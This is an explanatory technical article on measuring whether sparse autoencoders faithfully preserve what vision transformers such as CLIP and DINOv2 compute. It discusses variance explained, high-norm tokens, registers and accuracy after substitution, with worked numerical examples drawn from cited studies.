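# Measuring whether sparse decompositions of vision models preserve what the model computes

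## What does it mean for a sparse decomposition to preserve a vision model's computation?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a short weighted sum of learned directions. Activations are the lists of numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next. They are hard to interpret directly because a single number usually helps represent many unrelated things. The learned directions are often easier to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one direction in an image model responds to Rio de Janeiro's skyline, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag.

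Researchers use such directions to describe what a model has learned and what it relies on. But the rewritten activations only approximate the originals, so a conclusion about them holds for the model only if they preserve whatever the model uses. Researchers use fidelity measures to try to check this.

### Vision transformers, CLIP and DINO

Most image models in this literature are vision transformers, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The model cuts an image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed width. A 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-by-16-pixel patches yields 14 × 14 = 196 of these vectors, called patch tokens, each 768 numbers wide in the "Base" size. The model adds a learned position vector to every token and puts one extra learned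 vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), at the front.

The layers then alternate between self-attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to its input, so each token's vector is a running sum, called the residual stream. SAEs most often use activations from this stream. By the last layer, the CLS token summarizes the whole image.

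The model's training determines how the summary in the CLS vector can be used. In a supervised classifier, a final layer turns that vector into a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), has no fixed list of classes. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors (embeddings) in one shared space. Training used 400 million images with their accompanying text. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones. To classify an image, a user embeds one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence embedding is closest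 to the image embedding. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using its labelled training examples.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a vision model without labels or text. A student network receives large and small crops of an image, a teacher network receives only the large ones, and training pulls the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated moving average of the student's. DINO needs an added classifier to classify images, and Caron and colleagues reached 80.1% on ImageNet with a linear one. So "the model's output" means class scores for a supervised model, closeness to sentences for CLIP, and a vector for DINO. Anyone testing whether a decomposition preserves a model's outputs must first decide which outputs to compare.

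### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an activation x passes through an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z is the code, and each of its entries is the activation of one latent. The columns of D are the dictionary, and x̂ is the reconstruction. There are usually far more latents than numbers in x. Training minimises

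loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how much error is worth accepting for a sparser code.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (3, 4.5), and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The rows of E are the same three directions, with b = 0 and c = (−4, −5, −0.4). Multiplying x by E gives 3, 4.5 and 5.4. Adding c gives −1, −0.5 and 5, and ReLU leaves the code (0, 0, 5). The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The squared error is 0.25, compared with a squared length of 29.25 for x. With λ = 0.01, the loss is 0.25 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.30.

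This is a ReLU SAE, and its penalty tends to shrink activations, much as 5.4 became 5 above. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. With k = 1 and no offsets, the same dictionary keeps the full 5.4 and reconstructs (3.24, 4.32), with a squared error of 0.09. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested reconstructions at once, from coarse to fine. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) nests dictionaries of increasing size, while *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) nests increasing values of k.

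### Three senses of "preserve"

"Preserve" can mean three different things: that the reconstruction is close to the activation (close reconstruction), that the model's outputs stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation (same outputs), or that the latents correspond to the steps by which the model reaches its outputs (same steps).

A reconstruction can be close to the original activation and still change the model's output. Suppose a later layer labels the image "fox" whenever the second number of the activation exceeds 4.2. It would label the original (3, 4.5) "fox" but not the reconstruction (3, 4), although the squared error is under 1% of the original's squared length. Conversely, if later layers use only the first number, a reconstruction of (3, −20) would not change anything they compute, despite its large error. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*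 (2026) likewise notes that in real networks, a component that accounts for little of the variance can have a large effect on behaviour.

Preserving the model's steps is harder than preserving its outputs. Suppose that earlier layers built the activation (3, 4) by adding 3 units of a "stripes" direction, (1, 0), to 4 units of an "orange fur" direction, (0, 1). A dictionary that also contains (0.6, 0.8) can write this vector as 5 units of a single "tiger" latent. The reconstruction is exact, so every later layer receives the same vector and the outputs match. No measure computed from the reconstruction alone can distinguish this code from the one with two latents. But the tiger code is wrong about the steps, because it merges two that the model may use separately, for zebras and for foxes. It still gets a lower training loss, since it has one active latent instead of two and a penalty term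 of 5 instead of 7.

In dictionary learning, the question of whether the true dictionary can be recovered is called identifiability. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that recovery is possible when the dictionary's directions are close to orthogonal. When they overlap, several sparse combinations can produce the same vector, and heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in language models.

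Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover directions that are known in advance. They generated 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more frequent than others. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered 7–9% of the true directions and the TopK SAE recovered 43%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. Since 71% is a modest score, the experiment leaves open whether an SAE with a much closer reconstruction would have to recover the true directions.

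A result on the language model GPT-2 suggests that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations without its latents being steps in the model's computation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 that explain 99.6% of the variance. Of the 50 latents whose removal harms the model's predictions most, 47 have no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. If those latents were steps in GPT-2's computation, they should appear in both SAEs.

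In vision, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) includes a control in which the image encoder has random weights. SAEs reconstructed its activations about as well as those of trained encoders, with an R² (equivalent to variance explained) of 0.587 to 0.915. Classifiers using the resulting codes recognised anatomy poorly, with an AUC of 0.606 to 0.651, where 0.5 is chance. The best codes from the trained encoders kept at least 90% of an AUC of about 0.91. The low AUC in the control reflects how little there is to find in a random encoder, rather than a fault in the SAEs. But it shows that SAEs can achieve high reconstruction scores even when the activations contain almost nothing to interpret.

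How much this matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note he labels very preliminary, Olah (2025) argues that "much can be forgiven" when a dictionary only describes what activations contain. On that view, the tiger latent is a fair description because the activation does contain a tiger-like mixture. The latent becomes a problem when the dictionary is supposed to describe computation.

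In Olah's example, a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, is trained on a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate. When a single data point made up 5% of the training set, the transcoder developed a latent that detected that point and produced the full output for it, although the original layer doesn't treat that point specially. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar failure in a toy logic network, where transcoders spanning several layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps and still matched the network's behaviour. It is therefore safer to conclude from an SAE that a model represents Brazil than that it recognises the street because of its Brazil latent.

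### Why fidelity needs sparsity beside it

A dictionary can get a perfect fidelity score by copying the activation. It can use two latents for each number in the activation, one for positive values and one for negative. Since ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v for any number v, the reconstruction is exact and the model's outputs are unchanged. For a 768-wide activation, this takes 1,536 latents, with at most 768 active at once. The dictionary explains nothing, because its latents are just the original numbers separated by sign. Gao and colleagues limit their scaling law to small k, the number of active latents, because reconstruction "becomes trivial" as k approaches the width of the activation.

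At the opposite extreme, they describe an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1. It could hold one latent for every possible activation, which would make it perfectly sparse and accurate but useless. Reconstruction error therefore means little without both L0 (the average number of active latents) and the dictionary size.

Published vision SAEs are often nearer to the copying end than their scores suggest. In Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, an SAE on a middle layer of CLIP's residual stream explains 98.0% of the variance with an average of 2,068 latents active per token. The activation it reconstructs has 768 numbers. For the small language model GPT-2, the same paper gives a usual range of 12 to 74. Forcing the code to be sparser has a price: among the SAEs for patch tokens, the one at layer 9 explains 99% of the variance with 855 active latents, and the one at layer 10, trained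 with a far stronger penalty, explains 72% with 89. (These are different layers, so the comparison is only indicative.)

Joseph and colleagues leave open why images need so many latents. Each image token may carry more information, since their version of CLIP has about 50 tokens per image while GPT-2 has up to 1,024 per text. The training methods, which come from language models, may also suit images badly. Individual latents in a dense code could still be readable, but a score of 98% is not evidence that they are.

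The same caution applies when comparing designs. On CLIP embeddings, Zaigrajew and colleagues report a ReLU SAE that leaves 0.2% of the variance unexplained and a TopK SAE with k = 64 that leaves 17.2%. The ReLU SAE has much lower error, but 45% of its latents are active on a typical image. Since the dictionary is eight times as wide as the embedding, that is about 3.6 active latents for every number in the original embedding. Their Matryoshka SAE leaves 0.7% unexplained with 17% of its latents active, or about 1.4 per number. These shares are rough, since the paper lists 95% of the TopK SAE's latents at zero, while 64 active latents in a dictionary that size should leave over 98% at zero. The paper also uses "L0" for the share of latents at zero, so a higher figure means a sparser code, the reverse of the usual convention.

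### From concept factorisation to sparse autoencoders

Researchers were splitting image models' activations into parts before SAEs became the dominant way to do it. Several methods for convolutional networks, the main image architecture before transformers, extracted recurring "concepts" from the activations for images of one class. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that these methods all approximate a matrix of activations A by a product UVᵀ, where V is a dictionary and U holds the codes, but differ in their constraints. K-means clustering allows one concept per activation, principal component analysis (PCA) requires orthogonal directions, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative values, and an SAE limits how many entries of the code are non-zero.

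Their comparison already showed that a decomposition can have low error and still be unstable. On ResNet-50, PCA had the lowest relative error (0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means), but it was by far the least stable when they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images. It scored 0.38 on a measure where lower is better, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means.

SAEs for language models became popular in 2023, when two teams applied them to small transformers and found latents for DNA sequences, legal terminology and the like. By 2024 Gao and colleagues had trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. That year researchers also developed SAEs for CLIP, image generators and medical scans, and in 2025 Joseph and colleagues released more than 80 trained SAEs for CLIP and DINO. The methods for evaluating vision SAEs also came largely from work on language. *Evaluating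 the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) argues that structural measures carry over to images, while functional ones need adapting to visual content.

Four families of fidelity measure are now in use on image models:

- Variance explained compares the reconstruction with the activation, number by number.
- Accuracy after substitution puts the reconstruction in the activation's place, runs the rest of the model and counts correct answers.
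- Image-text retrieval checks whether an image still finds its own caption among many others, and a caption its image.
- Probe transfer checks whether a simple classifier trained on the original activations still works on the reconstructions.

Variance explained measures how closely the decomposition reconstructs the model's activations. Substitution and retrieval test whether the outputs stay the same, and a probe provides an output to compare when the model, like DINO, has no classifier. None of the four directly tests whether the steps that produce the outputs stay the same.

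## What does variance explained measure, and what does it miss?

Variance explained compares an SAE's reconstruction error with the error of a much simpler guess, which is to output the average activation for every input. For activations xᵢ with mean x̄, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

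FVU = Σ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Variance explained, also written R², is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the sparse autoencoder does no better than always predicting the average activation. FVU can exceed 1, which makes variance explained negative.

Many papers report cosine similarity as well:

cos(x, x̂) = (x · x̂) / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

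Papers that report cosine similarity average it over tokens or images. The measure ignores length, so a reconstruction that points in the same direction as the original but is half as long still scores 1.

The two scores are related. If the reconstruction has the best possible length for its direction, the error is perpendicular to it, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

cos² = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

A cosine of 0.90 therefore corresponds to a squared error of 19% of the original's squared length, which is a larger error than the cosine suggests. Zaigrajew and colleagues report a TopK SAE for CLIP with an FVU of 0.138 and a cosine of 0.930, and the formula gives 0.928. The match is close partly because they centre and normalise the embeddings first. When a few activations are far longer than the rest, the measured cosine can differ a lot from the formula's value.

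### One name for several calculations

Papers use "variance explained" for different calculations, which can give very different numbers. If an SAE reconstructs two activations, (10, 1) and (10, −1), as (10, 0), it loses the only difference between them. The usual formula divides the squared error by the activations' squared distance from their mean, which is also (10, 0). This gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 2/2 = 1, or 0% explained. Some papers divide by the activations' squared length instead, which gives 2/202, or 99% explained. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) both use this second calculation. The latter, a study of language models, points out the difference but keeps the customary name.

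A second variant, used in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), replaces the squared size of the error with its variance, so it ignores any error that is the same for every input. If the SAE reconstructs the two activations as (12, 1) and (12, −1), the error is constant and the score is 100%, even though later layers would receive the shifted vectors. The usual formula gives an FVU of 8/2 = 4.

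The FVU also depends on how it is averaged over tokens. Suppose one token lies at a squared distance of 10,000 from the mean and has a squared error of 10, while another lies at a squared distance of 100 and has a squared error of 50. Pooling them gives 60/10,100, an FVU of 0.6%. Taking the ratio for each token and then averaging gives 25%. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) pools, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) averages ratios, although both cite Zaigrajew and colleagues for their metrics. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) also computes the ratio for each token.

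The choice of tokens can matter more than the formula. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* leaves out tokens whose squared length is over 20 times the layer's median. These are under 1% of tokens, but they account for essentially all the reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15 of the language model Qwen3-8B. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for GPT-2 on data without such tokens, and its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 3.5 on all tokens and 0.093 on the ordinary ones.

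Leaving tokens out can also make the score worse. For a published set of SAEs for Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. FVU fell from 1.02 to 0.24 at layer 7 but rose from 0.23 to 0.33 at layer 18.

Even the length of the input text affects the score. One published SAE for the language model Pythia-160M scored 0.024 on 128-token pieces of text and 0.119 on 2,049-token pieces, probably because opening tokens, which tend to have extreme activations, make up a smaller share of longer pieces.

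Dividing every activation by the same constant doesn't change FVU, because the error and the variance shrink by the same factor. But dividing each activation by its own length gives every token a similar weight, which can change FVU greatly.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

FVU adds up squared errors over all tokens and directions, so those with the most variance count the most. In many transformers, a few tokens have massive activations, and in vision transformers these tokens are usually patches of uniform background. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the massive activations to a handful of neurons. In one layer, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on such patches, and the CLS token began to attend strongly to patches just after that layer's neurons fired.

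In DINOv2-base, a 2023 successor to DINO, Delisle and Tan found that the longest patch vector was 57 times the median length, so its squared length was about 3,200 times the median squared length. If one patch in an image is that long and the other 255 have the median length, that patch holds about 93% of the total squared length.

Such tokens can make one direction dominate. The direction along which activations vary most is their first principal component. Call its share of the total variance w₁. Any reconstruction error splits into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it, and because the two are perpendicular, their squared lengths add:

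total squared error = squared error along the component + squared error outside it

Now divide by the total variance V. The variance along the component is w₁V and the variance outside it is (1 − w₁)V, so

FVU = w₁ × FVU(first component) + (1 − w₁) × FVU(everything else)

Here each FVU on the right is the error in one part divided by the variance in that part. SAEs usually reconstruct a dominant component almost perfectly, because errors there cost the most in training. The first term then nearly vanishes, which leaves

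FVU(everything else) ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

Delisle and Tan tested this on patch tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2-base. They trained SAEs on 512 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs, and tested them on 128 more. The SAEs had 6,144 latents, with an average of 32 active per token. Total FVU was 0.013, so the SAEs explained 98.7% of the variance. But the first component held 96.19% of the variance, and outside it FVU was 0.343, about 26 times the total. Multiplying this FVU by the share of variance outside the first component gives the total FVU ((1 − 0.9619) × 0.343 = 0.0131).

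So an SAE with a score of 98.7% left a third of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The most extreme case in the paper is the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% unexplained outside the first component. The vision experiment used only one layer and few images, and more training data might well lower the 0.343. The factor of 26 would remain, because it depends almost entirely on w₁.

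This makes high scores hard to interpret without knowing w₁. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a variance explained of 0.9978 on patch activations and concludes that the code preserves most of the original information. If no direction dominates those activations, the code misses about 0.2% of the variance outside the top direction. That share would be about 6% if w₁ were the same as in DINOv2-base, and 73% if w₁ were 99.7%.

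### Registers change the score more than the reconstruction

Register tokens are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. A model can use them to store information it would otherwise write into background patches. Developers can train a model with registers or add one after training. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes the second method, which finds the neurons that produce the high-norm patches and moves their output into an added token. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the patch tokens of DINOv2-base with each type of register.

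| Model | Variance on first component | Longest patch ÷ median | Total FVU | FVU outside first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 57 | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Register added, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 19 | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Register added, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained with four registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 0.428 | 0.441 |

Total FVU is 33 times higher for SAEs on the model trained with registers than for those on the standard model, but FVU outside the first component is 28% higher. The version with two redirected neurons gives the cleanest comparison, because total FVU rises more than sixfold while FVU outside the first component rises by less than 2%.

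Most of the drop from 98.7% of variance explained in the standard model to 57% in the one trained with registers comes from losing variance that was easy to reconstruct. A dictionary containing only the first component, with a positive or negative weight, would explain 96% of the variance in the standard model and 4% in the one trained with registers. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that registers make a model much harder to decompose.

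The remaining rise, from 0.34 to 0.44, may be partly real, but it is harder to interpret. In the models with a w₁ of 4%, the first component is a fairly ordinary direction, so the scores in the last column don't leave out the same kind of component for every model.

Delisle and Tan's correction, which they call a bypass, handles the dominant component separately from the SAE. They compute the component from centred training activations, subtract each activation's projection onto it, and train the SAE on what remains. They then add the projection and the mean back to the reconstruction, so the model still receives the component, which language models use to direct attention. The bypass requires one extra number per token.

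On DINOv2-base, this reduced FVU outside the component only slightly, from 0.343 to 0.333, while removing a random direction as a control gave 0.344. FVU fell by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% on eight other language models. One reason for the gain is that, on tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for three of the language models used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the first component.

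Even with the bypass, total FVU understates the error outside the component. On DINOv2-base, total FVU was 0.0127, about 26 times lower than the FVU outside the component. Reporting the FVU outside the component solves this problem without retraining. Normalising each activation before scoring also helps. For one GPT-2 SAE, FVU outside the component was 10.9 times total FVU on the raw activations, but only 1.03 times on the normalised ones.

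### Scoring high-norm and ordinary tokens separately

The problem also appears when high-norm tokens are scored separately from the rest. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained SAEs on patch tokens from twelve models in four families: CLIP, DINOv2, DeiT3 (a supervised classifier) and SigLIP2 (an image-text model like CLIP). Each SAE had about 30 latents active per token. A patch counted as high-norm if its norm exceeded a threshold set for each model, from 60 for the smallest CLIP model to 1,000 for the largest DeiT3 model.

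| Model | FVU, all tokens | FVU, high-norm tokens | Cosine, all tokens | Active latents, high-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 0.923 | 13 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.176 | 0.042 | 0.873 | 14 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.913 | 16 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.911 | 7 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.115 | 0.001 | 0.917 | 15 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.912 | 29 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.123 | 0.081 | 0.941 | 20 |
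| DeiT3-B | 0.215 | 0.101 | 0.900 | 10 |
| DeiT3-L | 0.170 | 0.096 | 0.930 | 16 |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.948 | 13 |
| SigLIP2-L | 0.042 | 0.001 | 0.925 | 14 |
| SigLIP2-G | 0.116 | 0.001 | 0.918 | 10 |

In all twelve models, the SAE reconstructed high-norm tokens better than the average token, and with fewer latents. It may still have missed how those tokens differ from one another. They lie far from the overall mean, so if variance is measured from that mean, a few latents that reproduce what the tokens have in common are enough for a very low FVU.

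Ordinary tokens are therefore reconstructed worse than the overall FVU suggests. Cosine similarity gives a rough idea of how much worse, because it counts every token equally. For DINOv2-B, a cosine of 0.911 means that the reconstruction misses about 17% of a typical token's squared length, compared with an FVU of 3.9%. For DeiT3-S, whose high-norm tokens are less unusual, the two figures are close, at 11% from cosine and 12% from FVU. The DINOv2-B SAE therefore has about a third of the DeiT3-S SAE's FVU but a worse cosine.

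High-norm tokens can appear in one measurement of a model family and not in another. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) found two clearly separate groups of token lengths in OpenCLIP-B, an open reproduction of CLIP, but a narrow, symmetric spread in DINOv2-B. Delisle and Tan, however, measured a patch 57 times the median length in a model from the DINOv2 family. The layer may explain the difference. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the first component held about 93% of the variance in the middle layer and 11% in the last. Interpreting an FVU therefore requires w₁ for the same layer and the same tokens.

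Ro and colleagues also provide evidence that the part FVU underweights is useful. They shifted the crop of an image by one patch and checked whether each latent stayed on the same content. Stable latents, which did, were more active on ordinary tokens, while unstable latents were more active on high-norm ones. They then removed one group at a time from CLIP-B/16 and trained a linear classifier to label every region of a scene. The overlap with the true regions was 25.9 for the original activations, 26.0 without the unstable latents, and 11.7 without the stable ones. The results for whole-image classification were less clear, since removing either group raised accuracy in CLIP-L/14-336px.

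In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs for each kind of token at layer 8 of DINOv2-small, with and without registers. They defined high-norm patches as the 2.37% with the largest norms. The SAEs trained only on registers or only on high-norm patches reached a cosine of about 0.63, compared with 0.999 for high-norm tokens in the larger DINOv2 models that Ro and colleagues used.

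The two studies may have examined different things. A fixed percentage always selects some tokens, even if the model has no distinct high-norm group, and DINOv2-small may be too small to have one. The SAEs also differed, since Varma and colleagues used ReLU SAEs.

Varma and colleagues got their best variance explained, 0.809, from an SAE trained on all tokens of the model with registers. They suggest that including register tokens makes the activations easier to model. Delisle and Tan left those tokens out, which may explain why their SAEs scored far worse on a model with registers. If registers take over the extreme activations, including them would restore variance that is easy to explain. Varma and colleagues also used the formula that ignores constant errors.

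Interventions on poorly reconstructed tokens can be hard to interpret. Varma and colleagues set the five most active register latents to zero, decoded the result and put it back into the model. The similarity between the final patch representations before and after the intervention fell by 48%. Zeroing the five least active latents gave a drop of 47%, so the choice of latents hardly mattered. They attribute this to the registers failing as a group, and found that averaging out one register did almost nothing while averaging out two cut similarity by about half. Reconstruction error could also explain the drop, since a register with a cosine of 0.63 is already badly distorted before any latents are removed. Their comparison lacks a run with the full reconstruction and no latents removed, which would separate the two explanations. For high-norm patches in the standard model, the drop was only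 0.3%.

### Is any cut-off justified?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trains TopK SAEs on every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and a DINOv2 with registers, varying the number of latents and k. It keeps SAEs with an FVU below 0.15 and gives no reason for treating that level as acceptable.

The threshold of 0.15 also can't be carried over to other papers. This study standardises each activation separately and then divides the error by the uncentred squared length. Every token has equal weight, so tokens with large activations can't dominate, but anything that all activations share still counts as explained. In effect, the threshold requires a cosine of at least about 0.92. Under the usual FVU, it would be a different requirement. Among the SAEs of Ro and colleagues, the one for DINOv2-B would pass easily at 0.039 and the one for DeiT3-L would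 fail at 0.170, although DeiT3-L has the higher cosine. In the medical-imaging study, the best SAE for an image encoder with random weights would also pass, with an R² of 0.915.

The cut-off is easier to defend as a way to compare layers on equal terms. Holding FVU at 0.15 let the study compare how large a dictionary each layer needs. Deeper layers generally needed more latents or a larger k, except for the last two. The study also keeps the reconstruction error as a separate term in its account of the model, so the missing 15% is not discarded. But because the study kept only SAEs that met the cut-off, its results can't show whether 0.15 was a better choice than 0.10 or 0.30.

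A justified cut-off would have to mark the point where something else, such as the model's predictions, starts to go wrong. Delisle and Tan's language-model results suggest that no single value would work across models. Their SAEs had a total FVU of 0.0004 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.067 for Gemma-2-9B, about 180 times higher. Yet putting the reconstructions into the models raised the prediction loss by 0.115 for Qwen and only 0.080 for Gemma. FVU outside the first component ranks these two models correctly (0.330 for Qwen and 0.217 for Gemma), but it misranks Pythia-70M, which had the lowest value of the nine models (0.113) and the second-highest loss increase (0.176).

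### What variance explained is still good for

Variance explained works best for comparing SAEs on the same activations, with the same formula and a similar number of active latents. These SAEs all have the same w₁, so if they all reconstruct the first component well, total FVU is the FVU outside that component multiplied by a constant. Total FVU then ranks the SAEs correctly, even when it makes them all look better than they are. When Delisle and Tan doubled the number of latents in a GPT-2 SAE, total FVU fell by 12%, from 0.0068 to 0.0059, and FVU outside the component also fell by 12%, from 0.149 to 0.131.

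The ranking can fail when one method treats the dominant component differently. Whitening rescales the activations before training so that all directions have similar variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it multiplied total FVU by 2.4 while cutting the FVU outside the first component by 39%. Choosing by total FVU would have meant rejecting the whitened SAE, even though its reconstructions did less harm to the model's predictions.

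The score is also useful for spotting failures. An FVU above 1 means that the SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than a constant would, and one of Delisle and Tan's diverged training runs had an FVU of about 2.4 outside the first component. Reconstruction error also varies predictably with SAE size, which helps researchers decide how large an SAE to train. In the residual replacement study, a fitted formula based on the number of latents and k accounted for at least 99% of the variation in error in every layer of all three models.

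A poor reconstruction score doesn't prove that a decomposition has lost the information the model needs for its task. SpLiCE, for example, which writes CLIP embeddings as sparse sums of word embeddings, keeps high accuracy despite a low cosine similarity. If the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is exactly 0, the model's outputs are unchanged. For any other value, researchers have to substitute the reconstruction into the model and measure the outputs.

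## Does the model still give the same answers when reconstructions replace its activations?

Substitution tests directly whether a model's outputs survive a decomposition. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, applied it to a CLIP model, using an SAE with 49,152 latents that they named PatchSAE. The test has four steps:

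1. Choose a layer and a set of tokens. Lim and colleagues chose the residual stream after the eleventh of twelve layers, and all 197 tokens (the CLS token and 196 patch tokens).
2. Run the model up to that layer, pass each chosen activation through the SAE, and put the reconstruction in its place.
3. Run the remaining layers unchanged to get an image embedding.
4. Pick the class whose sentence embedding is closest, and compare that answer with the correct label or with the original model's answer.

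On ImageNet, Lim and colleagues found that the original model classified 68.25% of images correctly, compared with 64.82% when reconstructions replaced its activations. When they set every latent to zero, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. This control confirms that the final layer can't classify images without the information in the reconstruction.

The difficulty of the test depends on which layer and tokens are replaced. Here only one layer follows the substitution, so errors have little chance to grow. CLIP takes its image embedding from the CLS token alone, so errors in the patch tokens after the last layer would not change the answer.

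The test also has to leave out the reconstruction error. Researchers who edit individual latents often add this error back so that only their edits change the model's behaviour. But if nothing is edited, the reconstruction plus its error equals the original activation, so accuracy can't fall however poor the SAE is.

### Which errors change the answer

A small error can change the model's answer and a large one can leave it unchanged, as the earlier "fox" example showed. In zero-shot classification, if two classes have sentence embeddings t₁ and t₂, an error e in the image embedding changes the gap between their scores by (t₁ − t₂) · e, so only the part of the error along t₁ − t₂ affects that gap. Ten classes give at most nine independent directions of this kind, so if the embedding has 512 dimensions, errors confined to the other 503 can't change any answer. A test with 1,000 classes can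 depend on all 512.

When a reconstruction replaces an activation earlier in the model, the later layers determine which errors affect the outputs. A small error e changes the outputs by roughly Je, where J is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each number in the activation. An error that J maps to zero has almost no effect. Because the later layers are non-linear, J differs from image to image, so an error that is harmless for one image can matter for another.

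In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare several kinds of SAE trained on real activations from the CLIP layer that Lim and colleagues used. Their own design, the sparsemax SAE, lets the number of active latents vary by input. It subtracts a threshold from every latent's score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold set so that the remaining values add up to 1. For example, scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

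| SAE | FVU | ImageNet accuracy after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.098 | 63.7% |
| Sparsemax | 0.129 | 65.1% |
| TopK | 0.169 | 48.0% |
| BatchTopK | 0.278 | 61.1% |

The original model's accuracy was 67.3%. The BatchTopK SAE, which limits active latents across a whole batch of inputs rather than for each one, had the worst FVU, but its accuracy was 13 points higher than the TopK SAE's. About 19% of latents were active in the BatchTopK SAE, compared with 3% in the TopK SAE. That might explain the higher accuracy, but extra active latents should have lowered FVU too.

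### Accuracy, agreement and divergence

Accuracy after substitution is the usual score, but it counts only correct answers. Suppose the original model is right on 70 of 100 images. After substitution, 8 of those 70 become wrong, 8 others become right, and 4 wrong answers turn into different wrong answers. Accuracy is still 70%, although 20 answers have changed. Prediction agreement, the share of images on which the two models give the same answer, is 80%. In general:

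change in accuracy = newly right − newly wrong

disagreement = newly right + newly wrong + wrong in a new way

Disagreement is therefore at least as large as the change in accuracy, in either direction, and can be much larger.

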